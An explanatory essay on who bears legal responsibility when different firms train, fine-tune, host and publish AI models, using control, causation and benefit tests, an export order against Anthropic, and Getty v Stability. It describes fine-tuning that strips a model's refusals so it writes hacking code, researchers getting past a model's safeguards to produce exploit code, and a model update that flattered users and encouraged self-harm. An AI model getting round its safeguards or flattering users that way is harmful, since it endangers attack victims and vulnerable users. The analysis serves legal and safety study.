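# Who is responsible when different parties train, modify, publish and host an AI model: tests of control, causation and benefit

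## Who does what in making and supplying a model, and what are the three tests?

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into text, code or images. A company trains the model by feeding it huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than the original training. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish the weights for anyone to download.

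A model's weights are easy to copy and alter, so people often use a model without dealing with the organisation that trained it. If someone is harmed, several organisations may have contributed, and lawmakers, courts and the companies have to decide which of them should have taken precautions and which should pay. Most answers are based on who controlled the relevant decision, who caused the harm or who profited, and many combine these tests. The choice of test matters most for frontier models, the most capable at the time, because a mistake can affect very many people who have never dealt with any of the firms.

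In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 makers of large models, gathered more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, own, regulate or compete with one another. They call the result a network because firms often buy from and sell to each other in loops. A straight chain is easier to think about, and a short invented one contains most of the difficulties of assigning responsibility.

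### One model, four firms and a user

Firm A trains a general language model, which makes it the base developer. It chooses the data, the model's size and the behaviour to reward, and it trains the model to refuse requests for help with crimes. After some testing, A publishes the weights, so it is also the releaser. Downloads are free, but A's licence requires anyone who sells access to the model to pay A a share of the income. A knows more about the model than anyone else, including where it fails and how reliably it refuses when users try to get around its training, but A does not know who will use the model or for what. Before publication, A can keep others from getting the weights by delaying the release or by selling access instead, but it cannot recall the copies afterwards.

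B is a pair of programmers who download A's weights, fine-tune them on programming exercises in the hope of making a better coding assistant, and give the result away. B decides which exercises to use and whether to test the new version for anything except programming. The fine-tuning has the side effect of making the model comply with many requests that A had trained it to refuse. B could discover this in an afternoon by trying such requests, but B knows little about A's safety training and doesn't think to try them. Fine-tuning doesn't require A and B to communicate. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a fine-tuner can work without knowing how the original model was built, and its builders can work without knowing what fine-tuners will do. Before uploading the new version, B can still repair it, attach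 a warning or drop the project.

C operates a repository, a site that stores model files for others to download, but does not run the models. It decides what its rules forbid and whether to inspect uploads or wait for complaints. It knows only what the uploader wrote on the description page about most files. If C deletes B's file, people can no longer download it from C, but copies they already have are unaffected.

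D is an inference host ("inference" means running a trained model). It downloads B's version from C, runs it on its own computers and sells subscriptions. D chose this model over others, and it decides whether to screen requests, keep records and close accounts. It can find out what its customers are doing, and it is the only one of the four firms that can interrupt a particular use while it is happening.

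One of D's subscribers asks the model for a program that will break into a dental clinic's computers. The model writes it, the subscriber runs it, and the clinic loses its patient files and two weeks' income. The subscriber is plainly to blame, but is anonymous and probably has no money. So the clinic seeks compensation from the four firms, though it has no contract with them or the subscriber.

### Duties before the harm, liability after it

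The clinic is seeking compensation, so its claim depends on liability, which is an obligation to compensate someone after harm. A regulatory duty is an obligation to take precautions beforehand, which a public authority enforces whether or not anyone has been hurt. An authority might fine A for testing a model too little even if the model never injured anyone, and the clinic would receive none of that money. Teichmann (2026) notes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that fines under the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, do not directly compensate victims. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have linked regulatory duties to liability by letting courts presume that a firm's breach of a relevant rule of the Act had caused the harm. Teichmann still discusses the directive as a current proposal, but the EU has scrapped it, as the law firm Ashurst reported in early 2026.

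Liability takes several forms. In negligence, the victim has to prove carelessness. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* is the law firm's summary of a 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the British justice ministry backs. Under the English test it sets out, the defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and fallen below the required standard, and this failure must have caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. Under strict liability, the victim need not prove carelessness. Makers of defective products are commonly liable on this basis, although the taskforce considers its scope narrow for AI in England, where it generally covers AI inside a physical product but not software alone.

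Under joint and several liability, when more than one party is liable for the same harm, the victim may collect the whole sum from any of them, and that party must then recover the others' shares from them. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, says this usually applies when nobody can cleanly separate the parties' contributions. It moves the risk of a bankrupt or untraceable wrongdoer from the victim to the other defendants. If A, B and D were jointly and severally liable to the clinic, the clinic would very likely sue A and leave A to pursue two programmers for whatever they have.

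A&O Shearman gives a related example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust may have to compensate a patient for a fault in the tool even if it took every reasonable step, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. It can then claim a contribution from the tool's developer. Rules like these make the choice of defendant matter less, but the three tests are still needed to decide which parties could be responsible.

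### Control, causation and benefit

A control test makes a party responsible for the decisions it had the power to make or change. This test is unrelated to the research field called AI control, which tries to keep AI systems in check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a simple version of the test. It treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers at the bottom to the records of what the system did, and puts liability for a failed layer on whoever controls that layer. A document that names a customer as the system's owner does not by itself make the customer liable for layers it cannot control.

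In the clinic's case, A controlled the training and the decision to publish, B the fine-tuning and the decision to skip tests, C the listing, and D the unscreened service. This does not yet settle how to divide the loss among them. The result of the control test also depends on the moment it is applied to. During the attack, only D could stop it. On publication day, A could have prevented the whole chain of events and deliberately gave up that power. Someone who applies the test to the attack will blame D alone, while someone who applies it to publication day will start with A. Much of the argument about published weights is over which moment to choose.

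The case for a control test is that making a party responsible is pointless if it cannot act on that responsibility. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software suppliers have in some settings left their users to manage risks, which can undermine safety when the users lack practical control. It adds that some protections work more reliably when built into the model than when every downstream firm adds its own. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for a stricter test, under which a responsible party needs both knowledge and the ability to control. The clinic would do badly under this test, because A knew about the refusals but had no power over D's service, B had power over the fine-tuning but did not know what it had done to the refusals, and D qualifies only if it read its customers' requests.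 The test also rewards D for not reading them, unless it counts what D ought to have known.

Under a causation test, a party is responsible if its act contributed closely enough to the harm. Courts usually begin by considering whether the harm would have happened without the act. Without A there would be no model, without B the model would still refuse, and without D the subscriber would have no service to use. Only C can readily argue that the harm would have happened anyway, since B could have stored the file elsewhere, though D may say that the subscriber would have found another host. Nearly every party therefore meets this "but for" test, and the outcome depends mostly on what counts as "closely enough". Fewer parties are responsible if the test also considers whether the party could have foreseen this sort of harm and whether somebody else's free choice came between its act and the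 harm. On this narrower reading, the subscriber is most responsible, followed by B, whose fine-tuning removed the refusals, and then A, whose responsibility is considerably weaker.

Wang and colleagues explain that makers of general-purpose products tend to avoid liability because they cannot foresee most uses of what they make. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes arranged by phone, for example. The comparison is somewhat too generous to A, because A trained its model to refuse this kind of request and so must have foreseen that someone would make it.

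Experiments can provide evidence for the causation test. The clinic's expert can download A's original and B's version, give both the subscriber's request many times, and count the refusals. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects simulations like this, which vary the inputs or the guardrails, to help claimants prove their case. But the test can leave a victim with nobody to sue. APIL, the British association of personal injury lawyers, raised this concern with the taskforce about systems that keep learning. If a court treats what the system learned as a new event that breaks the chain between the developer's choices and the output, APIL fears the injured person may have no redress.

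A benefit test makes a party responsible because it profited from the activity that did the harm, an idea familiar from the slogan "polluter pays". D collected the subscription and A took a share, so both are liable. B earned nothing and so is not liable, although B's work removed the refusals. C gained very little from this one file. The test is attractive because a court can use the parties' accounts to decide who is liable, without tracing anything through the inside of a model. But if A had published without charging a licence fee, it would have taken the same risk with the clinic's computers and owed nothing, unless the test also counted indirect gains such as reputation or customers for A's other products.

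Under the control test, responsibility for the burglary falls on D or A, depending on when control is assessed. Under a narrow causation test, it falls on the subscriber and B, and under the benefit test, it falls on D and A together. B can therefore be the most responsible of the firms or not responsible at all, depending on the test.

### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "the problem of many hands" well before anyone was publishing model weights. When many people contribute to a computer system and something goes wrong, she wrote, the most obvious and immediate causes of the failure often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes her and applies the idea to machine learning. In the clinic's case, the immediate causes were a subscriber's typing and D's computers, but months earlier and elsewhere, A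 and B had taken the decisions that made the model dangerous. In effect, Nissenbaum was describing a gap between the results of a causation test and those of a control test.

Part of the difficulty is that knowledge is scattered along the chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm at the end may not know about a risk it has inherited. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only from the combination, as here, where A's model was fairly safe and B's exercises were harmless, but the two together were unsafe. Passing more information down the chain helps with the first problem but does little for the other two. Some information is also lost along the way. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a tool is built from several firms' models,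 explanations of its predictions become less faithful as the chain gets longer and wider.

Contributions also blend. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to soup rather than Lego bricks, which can be separated again unchanged. Their definition treats the chain as a graph in which each point is a model or dataset, and $h_v$ is the step that turns the inputs of component $v$ into $v$. The contributions are non-modular if two different sets of steps, each including $v$'s own step and those of its ancestors, could have produced the same behaviour in $v$. Someone who has only the finished model then cannot tell which set produced it. A companion definition says that control is dispersed if upstream firms could change their steps in such a way that no choice of $h_v$ would restore the old behaviour. If A had built some hazard into the weights, B and D might be unable to remove it with any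 adjustment of their own.

Blending causes trouble for legal rules that assume separate parts. Wang and colleagues discuss the American "component parts" doctrine, under which the supplier of a part is liable only if the part itself was defective, if the supplier took a substantial role in fitting it into the product, or if the fitting made the part defective. The doctrine works for brakes, but fine-tuning changes the part, so a court has to work out what each modifier altered and how that relates to the harm. This makes lawsuits longer and more expensive. In the clinic's case, the changes are fairly easy to trace because both versions are public. If A and B had kept theirs private, the clinic would have needed a court order to get started.

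Hilbert finds this less troubling, because the people who chose the training goal, the data and the service's safeguards are identifiable. Courts have always divided fault by rule and without exact measurement, so Hilbert thinks they can give each party a share according to how far its intentions shaped the output. Hilbert concedes that the shares are hard to prove when separate companies supply the data, train the base model, fine-tune it and deploy it, and would borrow a rule from American law on cleaning up polluted land, under which a contributor owes its share unless it can show otherwise. Hilbert seems right that responsibility can exist even when the number of parties makes it hard to prove. But it is hard to measure B's share by intention, because B intended every exercise in the fine-tuning data but had no intentions about the refusals.

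One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, as Cen and colleagues note, is a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot. If A had trained the model, fine-tuned it and run it for subscribers, A would meet the tests of control, causation and benefit, and the clinic would have one solvent defendant. There might still be no single person within A responsible for all the decisions, which is the first level at which Nissenbaum found the problem of many hands. A company can also be the base developer of one model and only the host of another, so its role has to be determined for each model.

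The meaning of "deployer" varies between sources. Reed and colleagues use it for a firm that adapts a model for a particular use. In the AI Act, a deployer is anyone that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, such as a hospital or a bank.

### A mixed approach: Teichmann's four principles

Few lawyers would rely on one test alone. Teichmann, a Swiss attorney writing in the law journal *SCRIPTed*, argues for dividing duties under the AI Act by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability together, and finds that the Act already reflects all four. He writes mainly about regulatory duties, though he expects control and foreseeability to influence courts on liability as well.

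Control means that a party's duties grow with its power over the design or operation of the system. The base developer chooses the architecture and the data. It also knows whether training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations over the whole training run), the level at which the Act imposes heavier duties. A deployer controls who uses the system and whether a human checks the results. Foreseeability makes each party responsible for the risks it is well placed to foresee. For the developer these are general risks, such as a model's usefulness for writing malware, while for the deployer they are risks of a particular setting, such as doctors relying too much on a diagnostic tool. Teichmann illustrates benefit with a bank that saves money through automated credit scoring and should put some of the saving into compliance. Capability covers expertise, money and technical access.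 A small firm that fine-tunes an open model cannot realistically retrain it to fix defects in the base model, so its duty might be to document the model's limits and test the narrower use.

The principles are not equally useful for dividing responsibility. Teichmann uses control, capability and foreseeability to divide the tasks under the Act's requirement of accuracy and robustness among developer, integrator and deployer. Benefit does not help divide them, since all three gain from an accurate system. When it is unclear whether a fine-tuner or the original developer is responsible, he recommends looking at who controls that aspect of the model and is capable of fixing it. Benefit serves here as a reason for imposing duties on commercial firms in general, and hardly ever as a way of choosing between them.

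The scheme also doesn't rank the principles, and they conflict when a developer publishes its weights. Teichmann accepts lighter duties for a developer that releases its weights freely, because it has given up control over later use and the burden should pass to whoever deploys the model. But the capability principle assigns responsibility to that same developer, because only it has the means to fix the base model. So does foreseeability, because malware is one of the general risks that Teichmann expects developers to anticipate. The scheme has a more specific gap for a small fine-tuner like B. B's narrower use was programming, and the model would have done well on a programming test, but that test would not have measured the refusals.

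## How much control is left after weights are published?

Teichmann would give lighter duties to a developer that publishes its weights, because it has given up control over later use. Whether that is fair depends on how much control the developer has given up. Control includes at least four powers. A base developer decides whether, when and to whom to release the model. It shapes what the model can do through its choice of training data and its safety training. It can monitor what people do with the model, and it can withdraw or correct the model if something goes wrong.

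A developer that keeps the weights private and runs the model itself has all four powers for as long as it offers the service, but one that publishes the weights keeps much less control.

| Power | If the developer hosts the model | If the developer has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on release | Can widen, narrow or end access at any time | Used up on the day of publication |
| Shaping what the model can do | Can retrain the model and add filters around it | Limited to what it built in beforehand, which others can alter |
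| Watching use | Can see requests and keep records | Can see only the use of its own service, if it runs one |
| Withdrawing or correcting | Can replace the model or shut it down for everyone | Can publish a better version, but old copies still work |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two of OpenAI's models to illustrate the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can also publish filters that check requests and answers alongside the weights,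 but anyone who runs a copy can leave them out.

Defenders of open weights accept most of this. In an industry letter against prohibiting open weights, hosted by Microsoft (2026), they concede that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. A developer that also hosts its published model keeps some control because it can stop hosting it, which Casper and colleagues think can make a model much less accessible. A licence may allow the developer to sue someone, but it doesn't let the developer shut down copies of the model.

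### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

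On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) puts the shutdown within hours of the letter. Anthropic could therefore withdraw its models completely, but it could not reliably cut off only foreign nationals.

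It could also correct them. Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what passes between the user and the model. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions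 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, it could have done almost none of this. By 12 June, computers in many countries would have held copies. Anthropic could have taken down its download page and offered the new classifier to people running the model, but those most likely to misuse it would have had no reason to install the classifier.

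Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replies that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a successor to the open-weight Kimi K2. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether open-weight models still in unrestricted use had the same capability. If they did, the government had shut down the model it could reach while equivalent ones stayed in use.

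The legal basis was also doubtful, because export law mainly covers transfers. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a customer of a hosted model sends requests and receives answers without ever seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology is not a release.

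The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard essay disputes this argument because the deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds, a week before the government lifted it.

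As Rozenshtein says, weights themselves fit export law much better because they are the technology. Yet the same regulations exempt software that its developer has already made widely available. A US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, would have controlled certain closed weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. A developer therefore becomes harder to regulate by giving up the powers that a regulator would want it to use, although it makes sense to direct orders at a company that can still carry them out. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, because by then the developer has lost control.

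### What a developer can build in beforehand

Before publishing, a developer can still decide what goes into the weights, so it matters whether safeguards built into them last. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this burdensome. How burdensome it is depends a lot on the kind of safeguard.

The most encouraging result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to prevent a model from learning about dangerous subjects at all, whereas developers usually train models not to discuss such subjects after learning about them. They compiled a list of terms associated with biological threats and flagged every training document that contained at least two. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents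 in the main stage of training. In another version, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the final stage and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, with and without the filters. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards. They tested the models on a public set of questions about relatively harmless biology that correlates with dangerous knowledge, rather than on real weapons instructions. When the models couldn't see a list of possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models were about as good as the unfiltered one at everything unrelated to biology.

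The researchers next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of text), more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text quickly weakened some of the added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

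A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, and none of the defences withstood every combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not much for anyone who can manage 100, though they expect attackers to have trouble finding good training data. Filtering also seems to limit a model's knowledge but not its compliance with harmful requests. Removing rude or harmful text did not reliably produce models that refused such requests, probably because a model needs no special facts to comply.

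OpenAI had less success with filtering. Before publishing gpt-oss, it cut several of the biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found gpt-oss about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. I suspect half of a very large dataset is still enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the results of filtering depend on how developers carry it out. They add that developers rarely disclose how much they filtered, which makes comparisons difficult.

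Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what would happen if OpenAI's safeguards failed. They simulated an attacker with technical expertise, OpenAI's own training methods and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained internal versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability.

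The team compared these versions with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it roughly equalled o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model. In cybersecurity, no version did better than o3, and none of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached the High level. OpenAI then published the weights.

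This is a much better test than counting how often the original model refuses, because it measures the model that a capable attacker would have. It helps the developer make a good decision about release, but gives it no control after publication. The result can also go out of date, because Wallace and colleagues used what was available in 2025, and copies of the model will still be around when people have better methods and tools.

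Neither approach would have helped firm A much in the dental clinic case. A relied on the model's refusals, the least durable kind of protection. It could have tried to filter out knowledge of how to break into computers, but that knowledge overlaps with what programmers and security staff need, and Casper and colleagues list separating the two as an open problem. A worst-case test could have shown that the refusals would not last, but A's only dependable precaution would then have been to delay publication or sell access rather than release the weights.

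### Buytaert's case for following control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal and favours open weights, proposes a control test in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He argues that publishing weights distributes control among several parties and that obligations should follow that control. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, distributors for showing where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it, product builders for what their systems are allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety. The government sets standards for cars and licenses drivers, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

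I find this argument persuasive for accidents. Suppose a model writes a command that would delete a company's database. Whoever built the product decided whether the command could run without a person's approval, and could easily have prevented the loss just before it happened. The model's developer might know nothing about the database.

It works less well for deliberate misuse, because the person in control at the end may be the wrongdoer. In Buytaert's own example, Drupal's volunteers respond to a reported security flaw by preparing a fix in private, publishing it and telling site owners to upgrade. This works because site owners want the fix, whereas someone using a model to break into computers wants the version without it.

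Buytaert concedes that when a model would greatly help people to cause a catastrophe, publication might be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control". He would let a government block the release in that case, but only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already make it, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just send people to another country or website. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

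It's reasonable to reserve bans for catastrophes, but a release is just as irreversible when the harm is small. A could not recall its model from either the clinic's attacker or a terrorist. Buytaert holds developers responsible for the decision to release, so A would presumably owe the clinic something, but he doesn't say how much or whether careful testing would be a complete defence. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models, but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

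Another weakness of his comparison with existing tools is that small increases in danger can add up. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that its release changed little, and nobody is responsible for the total increase. Wallace and colleagues relied on a similar comparison when they judged gpt-oss, but they warn about this problem and recommend considering the absolute danger as well.

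### Which moment counts?

A control test that considers only the time of the harm tends to place responsibility on hosts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues along these lines that the firms providing access to models are often best positioned to act. In the clinic's case, that firm is D. If the subscriber had instead downloaded B's version and run it at home, D would have had no part in the attack, and only the attacker would have had any control while it happened. No firm would then be responsible under this test, even though the clinic's loss and the conduct of A and B would be the same.

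If control is measured at publication, the test gives the same result for A and B in both versions of the story. The danger is that this makes A responsible for everything anyone ever does with the model, including things that no testing could have revealed at the time.

A fairer rule might judge each party's conduct by what it knew, or could have found out, when it last had the relevant power. A host keeps that power for as long as it offers the model. Anthropic was still offering Fable 5 when Amazon's findings came in, so it would have to answer for how it responded to them. A publisher loses that power once it releases the weights. It wouldn't have to answer for failing to recall copies, since that is impossible, but it would have to answer for publishing before it had checked carefully enough for problems. Because it can't correct mistakes later, it should have to check more carefully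 than a host does.

This also gives a developer a reason to delay publishing weights, which is irreversible. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which the developer first offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses and can change its safeguards or plans before publishing. The US government has also sought to examine models before release. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Developers can decline to take part, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

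## How have courts decided who released a model?

A duty to check a model carefully before publishing its weights is only useful if people can tell who the publisher is. This is easy when a company trains a model and uploads it to its own page, but harder when a company lends the computers, university researchers do the training, and the weights appear on the researchers' page while the company's chief executive tells investors about "our" model. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, came out this way in August 2022, and an English court later had to decide who had released it.

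The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an English company, in January 2023 for using its photographs to train the model. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped much of its case. It had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the copied images in Getty's complaint. Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had brought it into the UK. It also argued that the model sometimes produced images with imitations of the trade-marked Getty Images and iStock watermarks. Both arguments required Stability to have supplied the model. So in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the High Court judge, Joanna Smith (2025), first considered who was responsible for version 1 of the model.

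### How Stable Diffusion came out

The research came from CompVis, a computer vision group at universities in Munich and Heidelberg. In December 2021 several researchers, including Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of the company Runway, described a way to generate images with less computing than earlier methods needed. CompVis published its own model, and Getty and Stability agreed at trial that Stability was not responsible for it.

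Rombach then reached an agreement with Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder. Stability let Rombach and a colleague use a computer cluster that Amazon made available to it, and CompVis trained Stable Diffusion there. The training images came from lists of web links and captions compiled by LAION, a German non-profit that also received computing power from Stability.

On 10 August 2022 Stability announced a first release to researchers. From about 22 August the public could download versions 1.1 to 1.4, the code from CompVis's GitHub page and the weights from its Hugging Face page. Stability announced the public release on its website, linked to the CompVis pages and recommended DreamStudio, its commercial service for running version 1.4 on Stability's computers. According to Stability, by mid-October DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users and people had downloaded the open version more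 than 200,000 times.

Rombach joined Stability that autumn as head of research. In November the company published version 2.0, which it had trained from scratch, on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages.

### Why Stability did not release version 1

Getty argued that Stability would not have lent its computers unless the work was on its behalf or for its benefit. Stability replied that the investment was speculative and had brought it only goodwill. Smith found that Stability had taken part in the development, and one chat between employees suggested that it had done more than pay for the computers. But this did not make Stability directly liable, because direct liability for infringing copyright or a trade mark falls on whoever performs the act that the statute forbids, such as importing an infringing copy. Funding someone else's act is not enough, and Smith added that directing, commissioning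 or even procuring it is not enough either.

Getty also had Mostaque's messages. In June 2022 he asked an investor to support "our cutting edge open image model" and told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". In July he told colleagues that "we" would release the model on the GitHub pages of both CompVis and Stability. Getty argued that a company that raised money for a product, branded it and planned its launch must have controlled its release.

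Smith thought collaborators would naturally talk like this. She gave more weight to what had appeared in public. The Stability GitHub page that Mostaque had mentioned did not exist at the time of the release. The licence for version 1 named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as the copyright owners, and CompVis thanked Stability on its page for "a generous compute donation". In its own announcement, Stability credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work. But with version 2.0, Stability directed people to "our GitHub" and appeared on the licence as a copyright owner.

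Getty said that Stability had taken active steps to make the model available by linking to the CompVis pages. Smith disagreed, because a link only told people where to find the files. She concluded that Stability had not published version 1 on those pages and was not the "moving force" behind its publication there.

The court had little evidence on this point. Only one witness addressed it, and she confirmed only that the files were on CompVis's pages. Stability chose not to call Richard Vencu, a former employee who had worked on its training computers and joined some of the chats. Getty asked Smith to infer that his evidence would have hurt Stability. She declined because Getty had not first made out a case for him to answer. Another court could reach a different result if it had, for example, a contract giving the funder a veto over publication.

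Stability accepted that it had supplied version 1 in other ways. People could use version 1.4 through DreamStudio and version 1 through an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. The same model therefore had different suppliers, depending on how a user accessed it.

| Version and means of access | Who supplied it | Was Stability directly responsible for the supply? |
|---|---|---|
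| Version 1, downloaded from the CompVis pages | CompVis | No |
| Version 1, through Stability's API or DreamStudio | Stability | Yes, as it accepted |
| Later versions in the case, downloaded or hosted | Stability | Yes, as both sides agreed |

Getty argued in its copyright claim that downloading the model in the UK counted as importing it, but DreamStudio and API users never download it. Getty accepted that its copyright claim over version 1 failed if CompVis had made the downloads available.

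The ruling did not address joint liability, because in March 2025 Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable with Rombach, CompVis or Runway. English law can make a party jointly liable if it procures someone else's wrong or joins in a common plan to commit it. Smith's finding that the release was a collaboration helped Stability because only direct liability was at issue, but it might have helped Getty in a claim for joint liability.

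### Who answers for the outputs

A question in the trade mark claim was whether Stability or its customers produced the imitation watermarks. A company infringes a trade mark only if it "uses" the mark in the course of trade. Stability said its users were responsible for the images because they wrote the prompts.

It relied on several decisions of the EU's Court of Justice about intermediaries. In one, Google had sold advertisers the right to show advertisements to people who searched for a trade mark. The court held that the advertisers were using the mark, while Google only provided the technical conditions. In another, the court held that Amazon did not itself use a perfume's trade mark by storing the perfume for an outside seller. Under these cases, use requires "active behaviour and direct or indirect control" of the act.

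Smith thought Stability had both. It had trained the later versions, could have removed watermarked pictures from the training data, and had made the model available to the public. Under questioning, Stability's barrister withdrew the claim that the user was completely in control. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Getty, explained that users control what they ask for but not what the model was trained on. He said nobody can get a picture of a dog from a model trained without any. Stability's expert, Thomas Brox, agreed that the watermarks probably appeared because Stability had not removed watermarked images from the data.

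Both sides also accepted that no user would want a watermark, since it spoils the picture. Smith found it very hard to see how users could control something they had not asked for and did not want. Terms of service that made users responsible for their images did not change how much control Stability had.

This reasoning applied to downloaded copies as well as hosted ones. Stability had more control over DreamStudio, where its filters checked prompts and images, than over downloads. But it had chosen the training data and written the code for the downloadable versions it published itself. A developer can therefore have enough control to be responsible for an output it can no longer prevent. This fits the idea of judging a publisher by what it did while it still had control.

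The result for DreamStudio's version 1.4 is more surprising, because CompVis had trained it. Smith said that by offering version 1 through its own services, Stability took responsibility for those releases, including their training data. A company that runs someone else's model might therefore be responsible for choices made during its training. But Stability had supplied the computers and supported the group that compiled the data, so it is less clear that a host with no such connection would be in the same position.

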